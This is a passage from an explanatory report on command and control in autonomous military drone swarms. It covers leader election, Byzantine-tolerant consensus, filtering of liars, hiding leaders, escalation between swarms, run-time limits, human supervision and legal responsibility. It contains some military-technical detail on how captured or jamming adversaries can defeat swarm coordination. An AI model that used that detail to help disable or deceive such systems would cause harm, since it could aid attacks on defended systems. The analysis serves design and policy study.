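Peltier and colleagues also calculated flight paths for the defenders that would make the attackers reveal their tactic most clearly. This is a practical advantage over passive observation, but the test conditions favoured the defenders. The simulated battles were two-dimensional, the network received every attacker's complete track, and all attackers kept to one of four known tactics throughout. The network could not report that a tactic was new.

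A similar approach can find a leader. In *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025) trained a robot to push into a swarm and work out which member leads from how the members react. They report high accuracy in simulation, including with swarm sizes and speeds not used in training, and successful tests with real robots. In their simulation, the leader pulls on every follower at any distance. A leader that passes orders down several levels might be harder to find, because it would affect most of the swarm only indirectly.

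Recognising a swarm's tactic or leader amounts to a forecast only if the swarm carries on in the same way. This limit also applies to the work of Raveendra and colleagues, in which each robot used a single distance sensor to tell whether the whole swarm was gathering, circling or spreading out. Accuracy exceeded 95% on simulated data, but the recordings began after the behaviour had settled. The test data also came from later or separate stretches of the runs used for training, so accuracy on new runs could be lower.

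*AeroIntent* (2026) comes closer to testing a forecast, although it concerns the purpose of drone missions, not how a swarm organises itself. It tested how well programs could identify a mission's purpose from the first 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a series of radar observations. The best program scored only 2.87 points lower with 75% of the series than with all of it, but a defender who has to wait for that many observations may have little time left to act.

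Some patterns also appear with little warning. In a simulation described in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025), six agents began to circle a common centre only after about 100 seconds. A program given only the first 30 seconds could predict the circling only if the agents' movements in that time contained some sign of it.

### What each method can predict when the enemy adapts

An enemy can change the numbers that go into a forecast. If jamming raises the rate at which drones leave team A from 0.1 to 0.4 per minute, the team settles at three of the nine drones instead of six. The equation predicts this only if the engineer knows the new rate. A model checker can test a range of such values and find the worst case, but only among the enemy actions that the engineer included.

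An opponent can train its swarm to evade a learned predictor. Bachoumas and Artemiadis cite earlier work in which researchers trained swarms to hide their leader from a program designed to identify it. They suggest using their own probing robot in the same way, to train swarms that need to conceal their leader.

The table covers methods for predicting the group's result, the shape of its organisation and who holds each post. None of them predicts what an operator will expect. Researchers would have to test people to find that out.

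| Method | Result | Shape | Holder | What an adapting enemy can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate equations | An average, if it depends on how many units fill each role | Average size of each team | No | Change the rates, or tip an evenly split swarm |
| Probabilistic model checking | A probability, within the model | A probability for each arrangement | Only for groups small enough to follow each unit | Do something the model leaves out |
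| Proof for any size | Yes or no, from the threshold upwards | Yes or no, from the threshold upwards | No, since identical units are interchangeable | Capture a unit so that it breaks the common rules, or shoot the swarm down below the threshold |
| Simulation and sampling | How often it occurs in simulated conditions | How often each arrangement occurs | How often each unit leads | Create the rare conditions in which the swarm fails |
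| Learned prediction | Only indirectly, if the recognised tactic continues | Which of several known tactics or patterns the swarm is using | The likely leader, if the swarm has one | Switch tactics, use a new one or hide the leader |

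## How self-chosen command fails, and the limits that guard against it

Even with a forecast, a captured drone can send false information and an elected leader can give a bad order. Designers can guard against such failures with checks and limits, but each one also reduces what the swarm can do.

### When a leader's mistake spreads

A chain of command spreads a bad order as fast as a good one. Suppose drone 7 leads the search and misjudges its own position by a kilometre. It assigns the other eight drones strips of land outside the valley, and they fly there even though their own navigation works.

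Groups without a leader have a similar weakness if they agree by averaging. Each drone repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values until the values converge. If one drone never changes its value, the others drift towards it. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) notes that this may be acceptable when that unit is a legitimate leader, but that it also lets a single malicious unit easily disrupt the group.

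One remedy is for each drone to check orders against its own sensors. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, argues for this kind of self-reliance. A pilot told to fly in formation doesn't also need to be told not to hit the lead aircraft. Enloe wants drones that can likewise navigate and avoid collisions by themselves, even if this makes the swarm less precise.

Followers that check orders will also refuse some good ones. If each of eight followers wrongly refuses 2% of good orders, independently of the others, about 15% of good orders will get at least one refusal. Checks also don't help when all nine drones share the same mistake, for example because they carry the same outdated map.

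Designers can also cap the number of drones that one leader may direct. In the relay tree from the nervous-system example, a mistake by one of the two lower relays misleads only its three camera drones. A mistake at the top can still reach all eight drones below, so the cap needs to be combined with checks at every level. A cap also makes the hierarchy deeper. One leader could direct the other 39 drones in a swarm of 40, but a cap of three would require three levels below the leader. At the speeds used earlier, the lowest drones would then lag six metres behind the leader instead of two.

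### Why nine drones withstand two liars

A Byzantine unit causes more trouble than a mistaken leader because it can send different messages to different drones. Suppose an enemy controls drone 9 and the other eight drones split their votes evenly between drones 3 and 5. Drone 9 votes for both. Each candidate now has five votes, so the swarm has two leaders in the same term, which Raft is supposed to rule out.

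Raising the quorum to six votes prevents this. Any two groups of six out of nine drones share at least three members, so even if two of those are captured, the third still follows the voting rules and votes only once. However, five drones cut off by a ridge can no longer elect a leader. The higher quorum also doesn't prevent other kinds of deception, such as a captured candidate reporting a false log of orders.

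With three captured drones, no quorum works. Any two winning groups would have to share at least four drones to guarantee that one of the shared drones is honest, and that takes seven votes. Only six honest drones remain, so the captured ones could block every election by not voting.

The same limit applies to any method that relies on unsigned messages. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f Byzantine ones. To withstand them, all honest followers must carry out the same order, and if the leader is honest, it must be the order the leader sent.

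Three drones cannot meet these conditions if one of them may be lying. If drone 1 receives the order "search" from drone 7, but drone 2 reports that drone 7 told it to go home, then either drone 2 is lying about its order or drone 7 sent two different orders. Drone 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so it has to obey drone 7 in case drone 7 is honest. By the same reasoning, drone 2 has to obey the order it received, so if drone 7 is the liar, one honest drone searches and the other goes home.

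A fourth drone solves the problem. The three followers send one another what they received, and each acts on the majority. If drone 7 sends true messages, at most one of the three reports each follower holds is false, so the majority is correct. If drone 7 is the one sending false messages, all three followers relay accurately and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

To withstand more liars, the followers also have to report what others reported to them. The number of messages grows quickly:

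| Byzantine drones to withstand | Smallest group that can do it | Messages for one order among nine drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 7 | 400 |
| 3 | 10 | Impossible |

Without this protection, one order takes eight messages. Lamport and colleagues showed that the required group size is no smaller when agreement only has to be approximate, such as when the followers must attack within ten minutes of one another.

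The proof that 3f + 1 members are enough assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it and that a missing message is noticeable. Jamming can stop messages from arriving, so a drone silenced by jamming counts towards the limit f. A group of nine can tolerate only two such failures, so one captured drone and two silenced ones are too many. The method also needs a default order in case the leader sends nothing. The generals' default was to retreat, and the drones' could be to fly home.

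Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement is possible with any number of liars if no unit can forge another's signature. Two contradictory orders signed by drone 7 prove that drone 7 is lying. Each drone needs its own secret key, because an enemy who captured one drone could otherwise sign for all of them.

These methods protect the group against contradictory orders by getting followers to agree, but they don't ensure that an order is good. If a captured leader tells all eight followers to leave the valley, they all leave. Only checks and limits protect the group against harmful orders.

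### Ignoring extreme values

Drones often have to agree on a number, such as a common height. LeBlanc and colleagues published a method in 2013 that needs far fewer messages because each drone listens only to its neighbours. The method, known as W-MSR, does not try to identify liars. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) describes the steps, in which F is the number of bad units that the designers want to withstand:

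1. Each drone collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own and repeats the process.

Suppose F is 1 and drone 1 proposes a height of 100 metres. Its neighbours propose 98, 101 and 103 metres, and a captured drone sends 500. A plain average would be about 180 metres. Drone 1 instead discards 500 and 98 and moves to about 101 metres.

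According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), the honest robots are guaranteed to settle on a value between their own highest and lowest starting values if the network is well enough connected. This limit is useful when those values are close together. But if honest drones start with values spread from 50 to 300 metres, a lying drone can still shift the result a long way within that range.

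The required kind of linking is called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its drones, at least one group contains a drone with r or more links outside that group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives r = 2F + 1 as sufficient against F Byzantine units. If all nine drones are in range of one another, the smaller of any two groups has at most four members, each with at least five links outside the group. The network is therefore 5-robust and withstands two Byzantine units.

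With fewer links, the filter can block agreement even if no drone sends false values. For example, eight drones might form two groups of four, with each drone linked to the other three in its group and to one drone in the other group. One group starts with a planned altitude of 100 metres and the other with 150. With F = 1, every drone discards the single value that differs from its own, so the groups never agree. This network is well connected in the ordinary sense, because an enemy would have to remove four drones to cut it in two. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes a network of this kind.

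*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) notes that if removing 2F or fewer units can split a network, F coordinated liars can prevent some kinds of agreement, whatever method the units use. For example, if drones 7 and 8 are the only links across a ridge and they pass on different reports, the drones on the far side can't tell which one is lying.

*Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) warns that the linking requirements may be hard to meet in practice. Checking them is hard too, because testing robustness directly means comparing 9,330 pairs of groups for nine drones and about 100 trillion for 30. Drones also constantly make and break links as they move.

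Followers can use the same filter to adopt a value that a leader sends. The condition for this in *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) implies that at least one follower must receive the value directly from 2F + 1 leaders. Withstanding one bad unit (F = 1) would require all three relay drones to send the same order, so this method can't protect a swarm that depends on a single leader.

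### Removing liars with a shared record

Filtering leaves liars in the swarm. Some researchers try to expel them with a blockchain, a record that every robot stores and no single robot can secretly alter. In 2018, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo applied this to robots that had to reach a collective decision despite Byzantine members.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, describe a later version by Strobel's group and test its weaknesses. Robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles, 25% of it white, and estimate the white share. Each robot pays a deposit in digital tokens to submit an estimate. If the estimate is within ten percentage points of the swarm's current average, the robot earns tokens. Otherwise it gets nothing, so a robot that keeps sending false values eventually runs out of tokens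 and can't submit more estimates.

This worked when Zakir and colleagues gradually added crude liars, which always reported 0%, to a healthy group of eight robots. It failed when half of the original group were liars, because they pulled the average towards zero and made honest robots that joined later look like outliers.

Cleverer liars read the public rule and reported nine points below the average, just inside the limit. A simplified calculation shows the effect. If honest robots always report 25%, the average settles at

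25 − 9 × (liars ÷ honest robots)

Two robots sending false reports in a group of eight lower the result to 22%, and four lower it to 16%. If there are more than about ten such robots for every nine honest ones, the honest reports fall outside the limit and the rule starts excluding them instead of the false ones.

Zakir and colleagues' remedy is to keep the tests secret and let the robots vote. Each robot judges the others by its own method and submits a list of suspects, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. A new robot may vote only after it has contributed a set number of valid estimates. In simulations, when the swarm required ten estimates instead of one, it wrongly expelled fewer robots and caught about as many liars or more. A new robot could join only when another left, so an enemy could not flood the vote with invented members.

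The cleverer liars were still hard to remove. In one experiment they still made up about a third of the swarm, the share at which agreement without signatures breaks down. Voting also expelled some honest robots, because the tiles lay in clusters and a robot in an unusual spot could correctly report an unusual value. In a search, the drone with the most unusual report may be the one that has found something.

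### Finding and hiding the leader

An enemy who knows which drone leads can shoot it down first. Three research groups have measured how easily an observer can find the leader. Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, trained a neural network to identify the leader from five seconds of movement. Deka, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that can do this from recordings of any length. Bachoumas and Artemiadis used the probing robot described in the previous section.

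| Study | Simulated swarm | Correct identifications | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 9 quadcopters with hand-tuned controls | 86.9% | 1 in 9 |
| Deka and colleagues | 6 robots that did not hide their leader | 99% | 1 in 6 |
| Bachoumas and Artemiadis | 19 robots at 0.3 metres per second | 75.8% | 1 in 19 |
| Bachoumas and Artemiadis | 19 robots at 0.5 metres per second | 70.7% | 1 in 19 |

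The first two observers had exact positions for every robot. Zheng and colleagues call their observer very powerful but not very realistic, though moderate errors in the measured positions reduced its accuracy only slightly.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to hide the leader. They used a search program to adjust 15 numbers that control how the drones keep their distance, line up and follow the leader. The program kept the settings that gave good flight and increased the observer's errors, and the observer was retrained after each round. After 50 rounds, the program had found settings that made flocks fly well and hide their leader better. Zheng and colleagues scored concealment by the size of the observer's errors, so there is no single detection rate to compare with the 86.9%. The flocks that hid their leader better tended to be slightly slower and less smooth, and leaders on straight routes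 seemed harder to hide.

A method that hides a team's leader from one observer may not hide it from another. Deka and colleagues showed videos of robot teams to about 30 people for each method. People found the leader more easily in teams using Zheng and colleagues' method than in trained teams that made no attempt to hide it, because the leader in Zheng's teams flew visibly ahead.

In Deka and colleagues' method, the robots were trained to maximise a score that fell whenever an artificial observer found the leader. The leader learned to stay inside the group, and sometimes a follower seemed to be in front. People were worse at finding the leader in these teams than in any of the others, and the robots reached their goal only slightly less efficiently. But the artificial observer had learned only from teams that did not hide their leader, so an enemy who studied the new behaviour might do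 better.

Information flow can also reveal leaders, as position can. *Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders* (2014) simulated a swarm in which 15% of the members were leaders that nobody could pick out by eye. They could be identified using transfer entropy, the measure of influence described earlier. The leaders received markedly less information from the group than the followers did, because they had a direction of their own.

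Hiding a leader from the enemy can also hide it from the operator, unless the leader identifies itself over a protected link. Designers can instead make the leader easy to replace, but the swarm then has no leader for a time after each loss. A swarm designed to have no leader only partly avoids the problem because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a few robots may receive the commander's instructions before the rest, and an enemy can target those.

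### Authority that grows by merging

In the nervous-system design, when two groups meet, one leader becomes the other's subordinate and brings its robots along. Suppose the nine drones meet twelve that another commander sent to guard a road. If drone 8 wins the comparison of numbers, it directs 21 drones, although no person gave it more than nine. It may also send the road group into the valley, which the second commander never approved.

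Every step in this merger follows the rules, so checking for faulty drones will not prevent it. The remedy is to treat authority as something that a leader can pass on but never enlarge. Before launch, the commander signs a mandate that states four things:

- which drones the leader may direct
- what it may order them to do
- where
- until when.

If drone 8 appoints drone 9 to lead three camera drones, drone 9's mandate can be narrower than drone 8's in any of these respects, but not wider. When the groups meet, they may share their positions to avoid collisions. But drone 8 can't direct the road group's drones, because its mandate does not list them.

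Mandates also have to expire, or a leader that lost contact with its commander could act on an old order indefinitely. A mandate can end at a set time, at the edge of an area or after a set period without contact. A new leader has to inherit the old deadline. If each election reset the deadline, a swarm that kept losing leaders could extend its authority for as long as it had drones.

Requiring commanders to authorise mergers between groups reduces flexibility. If jamming cuts off two groups and each loses most of its drones, the survivors may be unable to form one team, even if they are flying side by side. Commanders can authorise a merger before launch, but only with groups they expect to meet.

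Under Zakir and colleagues' probation rule, a looser alternative, newcomers may join and work at once but must earn their vote. This suits a swarm that needs reinforcements, but a patient enemy could supply good data for a while and then start lying.

### When two swarms react to each other

The failures described so far arise within one swarm, but there is a further risk when two opposing swarms respond to each other's movements faster than people can intervene.

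Two swarms might face each other across a border, each programmed to answer approaching drones with 1.5 times as many of its own. One side moves two drones towards the border. The other sends three, the first side raises its number to 4.5 on average, and so on. After six responses the number is about 23. If each response takes ten seconds, this happens within a minute. Neither program contains an instruction to mass at the border, so the build-up is emergent. Engineers on one side can't simulate it reliably, because they don't know the other side's rule.

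Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, adds the problem of misperception. Operators already struggle to tell what their own swarm is doing. An adversary knows even less and probably can't tell whether the drones are armed or only taking photographs, so an unarmed swarm that strays across a border may look like an attack. Verbruggen also cites researchers who think a mission may be hard to abort once a swarm behaves dangerously, and considers this an even greater problem when two emergent swarms interact.

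Such encounters may not lead to war, for several reasons. The build-up in the example depends on each side responding with 1.5 times as many drones. If each side responded with 0.8 times as many, the numbers would shrink from two drones to fewer than one after six responses. Drones massed at a border also need not fire, and designers can require human approval before they do. Even a shooting incident may stay limited if only machines are lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

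There is also little evidence either way. No public record describes two self-organising military swarms escalating a conflict on their own, but Verbruggen expected operational swarms to be decades away, and small groups were in combat within a few years. The failure is plausible, but the argument gives no basis for estimating how often it would happen. It is most worrying when both swarms are allowed to fire without human approval, because then neither side has a step where a person could interrupt the exchange.

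Capping a swarm's response helps limit escalation even if its operators know nothing about the other side's software. If the first swarm never sends more than four drones, a rival that answers with 1.5 times as many stops at six. However, a real attacker can then send seven and face only four. Waiting for a person to approve reinforcements has a similar drawback, because it gives the attacker more time.

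### Limits that no leader can override

A run-time limit is a bound that each drone enforces during the flight. Before a command from the drone's movement-planning software reaches the motors, a small onboard program checks it against the stored limits. The program passes on commands that comply and replaces the others with a safe action, such as circling or turning back.

If the captured leader in the example ordered every drone out of the valley, each would start to turn 90 metres before the edge, as calculated earlier, and ignore the rest of the order. The limit works the same way when a network split produces two leaders, or when a drone starts leading by accident, as a V2U may when it jumps its queue.

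These limits work only if no leader can change them and the drone can check them with its own sensors. The substitute action must also be safe, which turning back may not be if another drone is close behind. Limits can also conflict. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness* uses a run-time limit to keep the robots linked densely enough for filtering to work. Such a limit holds drones together, but a search requires them to spread out. If a drone near the edge of the search area can stay linked only by crossing that edge, the designers must have decided in advance which limit takes priority.

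Limits on single drones do not automatically limit the group. Suppose the commander allows a swarm of nine drones a total of 18 minutes of low flight over a village. If jamming stops the drones from keeping a common count, each could use the full 18 minutes, for a total of 162. Giving each drone its own two minutes before launch keeps the total within 18, even if the radio links fail. The drawback is that the other drones cannot use the minutes of a drone that crashes, so if four crash before using their share, eight of the 18 minutes are lost.

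### AERoS: building a case that the limits hold

Someone still has to show that the chosen limits are the right ones and that the swarm obeys them. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for this. They adapted it from earlier guidance on machine learning because existing robot standards cover individual robots but not the safety of a whole swarm. It has six stages:

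1. Define the swarm's task, surroundings and hazards, including how the failure of one robot could spread through its neighbours.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements.
3. Decide what data and tests the designers need.
4. Design the rules for individual robots that should produce the desired group behaviour.
5. Verify the behaviour against the requirements, by formal methods, simulation or physical tests.
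6. Install the software on the real swarm, test it again and record where reality may differ from the tests.

At each stage the designers write down how the evidence supports their safety claims. Together, these arguments form a safety case that others can examine. If a problem appears, the designers go back to an earlier stage.

The example is a swarm of robots that store coats at public events. Its requirements include:

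- fewer than one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults
- fewer than 10% of the robots standing still outside the delivery site at any time
- a speed below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a visitor
- one trained person monitoring 5 to 20 robots at a time
- fewer than five robots asking a trained person for help at once.

Each robot could enforce the speed limit itself, but no robot can enforce the 10% limit alone, because it applies to the whole group. Other requirements limit how much worse the swarm may perform when parts of it fail. For example, if 10% of the robots lose all communication, the increase in serious collisions must stay below 0.1%.

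Abeywickrama and colleagues say that their process suits any type of swarm, including flying ones. *AERoS* does not include a complete worked example, and the validation it describes consists of an expert review and simulations of a room four metres square. The coat robots also face no enemy. Jamming could cut off all nine drones at once, which is far beyond a 10% communication fault, and nobody could then monitor 5 to 20 drones. A military version would need requirements for jamming that cuts off every drone.

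The 2024 paper *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* builds on the AERoS requirements and addresses the verification stage. It compares results from different methods and uses simulation data to make its mathematical model more accurate. The gap it found between model and simulation, described earlier, supports using more than one kind of evidence in a safety case.

### What the nine drones lose when the human link fails

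The drones take off at 10.00 to search a valley of 24 square kilometres. The six camera drones together cover 0.2 square kilometres a minute, so they should finish at noon. The commander regularly sends a signed and dated message, and the relays pass it on. Each drone stores three permissions that lapse if these messages stop:

| Permission | Lapses after the last message | If the last message is from 10.40 |
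|---|---|---|
| Fly low for a closer look | After 1 minute | 10.41 |
| Follow a trail into a side valley | After 10 minutes | 10.50 |
| Search the main valley | After 30 minutes | 11.10 |

The link fails at 10.40, when the drones have searched eight square kilometres. A minute later they may no longer fly low, so a camera drone that spots a vehicle under trees has to photograph it from above. From 10.50 they may not leave the main valley. At 10.55 drone 7, the leader, crashes, and the others elect drone 3. The new leader can redistribute the remaining strips, but it can't restore the lost permissions or extend the deadline. At 11.10 the drones fly home.

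By then they have covered 14 square kilometres, so the limit leaves ten, or about 42% of the valley, unsearched. If the link returns at 11.05, the main search loses nothing. The commander could have set the last period at 80 minutes, which would have let the drones finish. In each extra minute they would search another 0.2 square kilometres, but nobody could correct the swarm during that time.

The limit holds even if an enemy has captured a relay. The enemy can't use the relay to forge the commander's signature, and the date on each message prevents the reuse of old ones. But the enemy can withhold messages at the relay or block them with a jammer, and doing either for 30 minutes ends the search without shooting down any drones.

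A longer period makes this harder, but for some permissions no period is acceptable. If the drones carried weapons and each strike needed fresh approval, the swarm would be unable to strike as soon as the link failed.

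## Human control, responsibility and the law

A rule that a person must approve each strike is useful only if that person can judge the requests. In a swarm, one person may have to watch dozens of machines.

### Can one person supervise a hundred robots?

A simple estimate uses two times: how long a machine can work unattended, and how long the operator then has to spend on it.

number of machines = time unattended ÷ time of attention + 1

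If a drone can fly alone for two minutes and then needs ten seconds of attention, one operator can handle 120 ÷ 10 + 1 = 13 drones. To direct 100, the operator has to give orders to whole groups and let the drones in each group divide the work.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of the person who commanded Raytheon BBN's swarm of drones and ground robots in the last field exercise of OFFSET, the DARPA programme on urban swarms. An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions, often under difficult conditions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on real-world missions.

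This doesn't show that one person can supervise 100 armed robots. The commander belonged to the team that built the system, and a commander can finish a mission without noticing a wrong target, for example by being overloaded and approving whatever the software proposes.

Approving strikes one by one also takes longer as the group grows. If a careful check takes 30 seconds and 40 drones each propose a target at once, the last drone waits 20 minutes for an answer. With three drones, the usual size of Swarmer's groups in Ukraine, the wait is 90 seconds.

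### Orders that come too early

Operators can also make things worse by intervening at the wrong moment. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) coined the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm sometimes does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while before giving the next order.

Suppose the nine drones fly side by side in a line 900 metres wide. The commander has told them to narrow the line to 100 metres, and every minute they halve the difference between the current width and the target. The commander now decides that 500 metres would be better.

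- If the commander sends the new order at once, the line is 400 metres too wide. The excess halves every minute, so the line needs about 5.3 minutes to get within 10 metres of the new width.
- If the commander waits one minute, the old order brings the line to exactly 500 metres. The new order then only has to keep it there.

Waiting helps because the old target is further away, so the drones close up faster under the old order. To use this, the commander must know how the swarm moves and how far it has got.

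People can learn, to some extent, when to give a swarm a new instruction. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants decided when to give a simulated swarm a new shape. They learned to come close to the best timing, and they could do better when the display showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on.

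A change of formation can wait until the swarm settles, but an order to stop an attack has to work even while the drones are manoeuvring or electing a leader. This is a reason to let each drone obey a stop order directly, without waiting for a leader to pass it on.

### How supervision weakens

Verbruggen describes several other obstacles, many of which also affect operators of single machines. Under supervisory control, the machine works by itself while a person watches. This is less tiring than direct control, in which the person steers the machine, and it lets one person oversee several machines. But supervisors get bored and lose focus. In an emergency they first have to work out what the system is doing, and they may decide too quickly if there isn't time for that.

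Operators can also trust a machine too much or too little. A person who has approved 50 correct targets may stop looking closely at the next one. Verbruggen warns that people who formally decide to strike may still not be meaningfully engaged in the decision. Human review can work, as when commanders in the Swarm Forge competition rejected civilian trucks that drones had proposed as targets. They might not have caught the same mistake after hours of correct proposals.

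The design of the controls matters too. Verbruggen compares two American air defence systems. Commanders using Aegis, a ship-based system, write their own rules for how it may operate on each new mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before it can fire. Patriot's operators choose from preprogrammed modes. Some experts therefore argue that Aegis captures the commander's intent, while Patriot captures its designers' and testers' intent. A swarm commander who picks behaviours from a library is closer to a Patriot operator, while one who sets the targets, area and deadline for each mission is closer to an Aegis commander.

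Armed forces want cheap drones, but these also make human control harder because their simple sensors and radios give the operator less information.

### Two standards, tested on one order

The best-known standard for autonomous weapons is "meaningful human control". Verbruggen notes that even its supporters disagree about what it requires. In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, lists four elements:

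- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of intervening in time
- accountability to a certain standard.

The Pentagon uses a different phrase in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. It does not require manual control, because people can also use their judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

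To compare the two standards, suppose that drones 4, 5 and 6 now carry warheads. At 10.00 the commander authorises attacks on rocket launchers in the valley until noon. The swarm elects drone 7 as leader. At 11.50 drone 7 detects an object that its software classifies as a launcher and orders drone 4 to strike it, without any person seeing the order.

Under Moyes's first element, the commander needs to know what any leader may order, but it matters little that nobody could predict drone 7 would lead. The third element is the hardest to satisfy because the last human judgement is almost two hours old. The commander's decision did not account for any refugees who have arrived on the road since then. A chance to cancel the strike would help if the link works and the commander has enough time to look.

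The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set a looser test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts. It must also be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. The strike could pass this test because a person need not give each order. It would fail if the software had no way to detect refugees beside the launcher.

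The American standard is easier to meet. The commander chose the kind of target, the area and the deadline, and that may be enough judgement in an empty valley. Blaze Media's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column, compares this with the statuses that commanders already set for air defence. "Weapons free" allows attacks on anything not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only on targets identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. The column proposes allowing autonomous weapons to operate under the looser statuses against warships in the Taiwan Strait, but requiring a person to authorise each attack in central Tehran.

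This comparison is imperfect because a soldier under "weapons tight" still has to identify the target, whereas here drone 7's software does it. The setting therefore limits the drones' attacks only if the software can tell a launcher from a bus.

Neither standard treats drone 7's order as human judgement. If drone 7 passed the task to drone 4 through drone 8, the chain of command would be longer, but no more people would have considered the strike.

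### The responsibility gap

Suppose that drone 4 hits a bus. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Sparrow argues that nobody may be justly responsible for such a death. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The argument goes like this:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
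2. If an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The designers are not responsible if they warned users that the machine might choose wrong targets. The more autonomous it is, the less they determine its choices.
4. The commander is not responsible, because the orders did not determine which target the machine would choose.
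5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish something that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using such a weapon is unjust.

Critics of this argument usually reject its fourth premise. They argue that whoever launches the swarm chooses to take a risk and is responsible for the result, even without choosing each target. If testers told the commander that the swarm mistakes one bus in 200 for a launcher, and the commander sent it over a busy bus route, the commander is responsible for that choice, whichever drone gave the final order.

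Sparrow accepts that commanders can answer for weapons that sometimes go astray, but thinks it becomes less fair to blame them as machines make more of their own choices. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. This guarantees that someone will answer for a death, but critics can say that it only names a person to punish, without showing that the person did anything wrong.

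Sparrow's fourth premise is weak when a rule sets the hierarchy. A drone that becomes leader because its timer ran out first has not made the kind of choice he had in mind, and the commander accepted the election rule by launching the swarm. The premise is more plausible when the roles and targeting decisions come from training, since there may be no written rule that the commander could have understood and accepted.

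The reply also works better for some accidents than for others. The table gives possible causes of the strike on the bus.

| What went wrong | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that the software often confused buses with launchers | The commander |
| The maker hid bad test results | The maker's managers or engineers |
| An officer forgot to load the boundary of the search area | That officer |
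| Drone 4 came from another commander's group, which merged with this one in flight | The people who allowed the merger, or failed to prevent it |
| The enemy tricked the software in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen | Perhaps nobody on the launching side |

Only the last row comes close to Sparrow's gap. In the fourth, two people launched the drones and neither planned the attack, a difficulty particular to self-organising groups. The signed mandates described earlier would settle in advance which drones each commander had placed under a leader.

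Moral blame, criminal guilt and a state's liability are separate. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction, so a careless launch may be a serious failure of duty without being a war crime. A state can owe reparations for unlawful acts by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty.

Investigators need evidence in every case, and drone 4 may have destroyed its own records when it hit the bus. If the swarm uses Raft, the logs on the other drones could still show that the strike order came from drone 7. Investigators would also need the images drone 7 used, but these are in the logs only if the designers included them.

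### Why command responsibility needs human subordinates

"Command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in law than the phrase suggests. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if three conditions are met:

- The commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over them.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so.
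- The commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution.

The doctrine of command responsibility requires a crime by someone other than the commander. Drone 4 cannot commit one, because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, and no prosecutor can put it on trial. Electing drone 7 as leader does not make it a commander in law or create a legal rank between the human commander and drone 4.

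The doctrine of command responsibility still covers the people around the swarm. If an officer repeatedly sends armed drones to attack villages and the officer's superior knows but does nothing, the superior may be guilty under that doctrine. A commander who personally uses a swarm to attack civilians is directly responsible, whether or not they had subordinates.

A gap remains when a commander keeps using a swarm after learning that it makes mistakes. States could create a similar duty here, such as a duty to ground a swarm after a known fault until engineers have examined it. This would require commanders to supervise equipment properly, so a court would not have to treat drones as soldiers.

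### What a weapons review can examine

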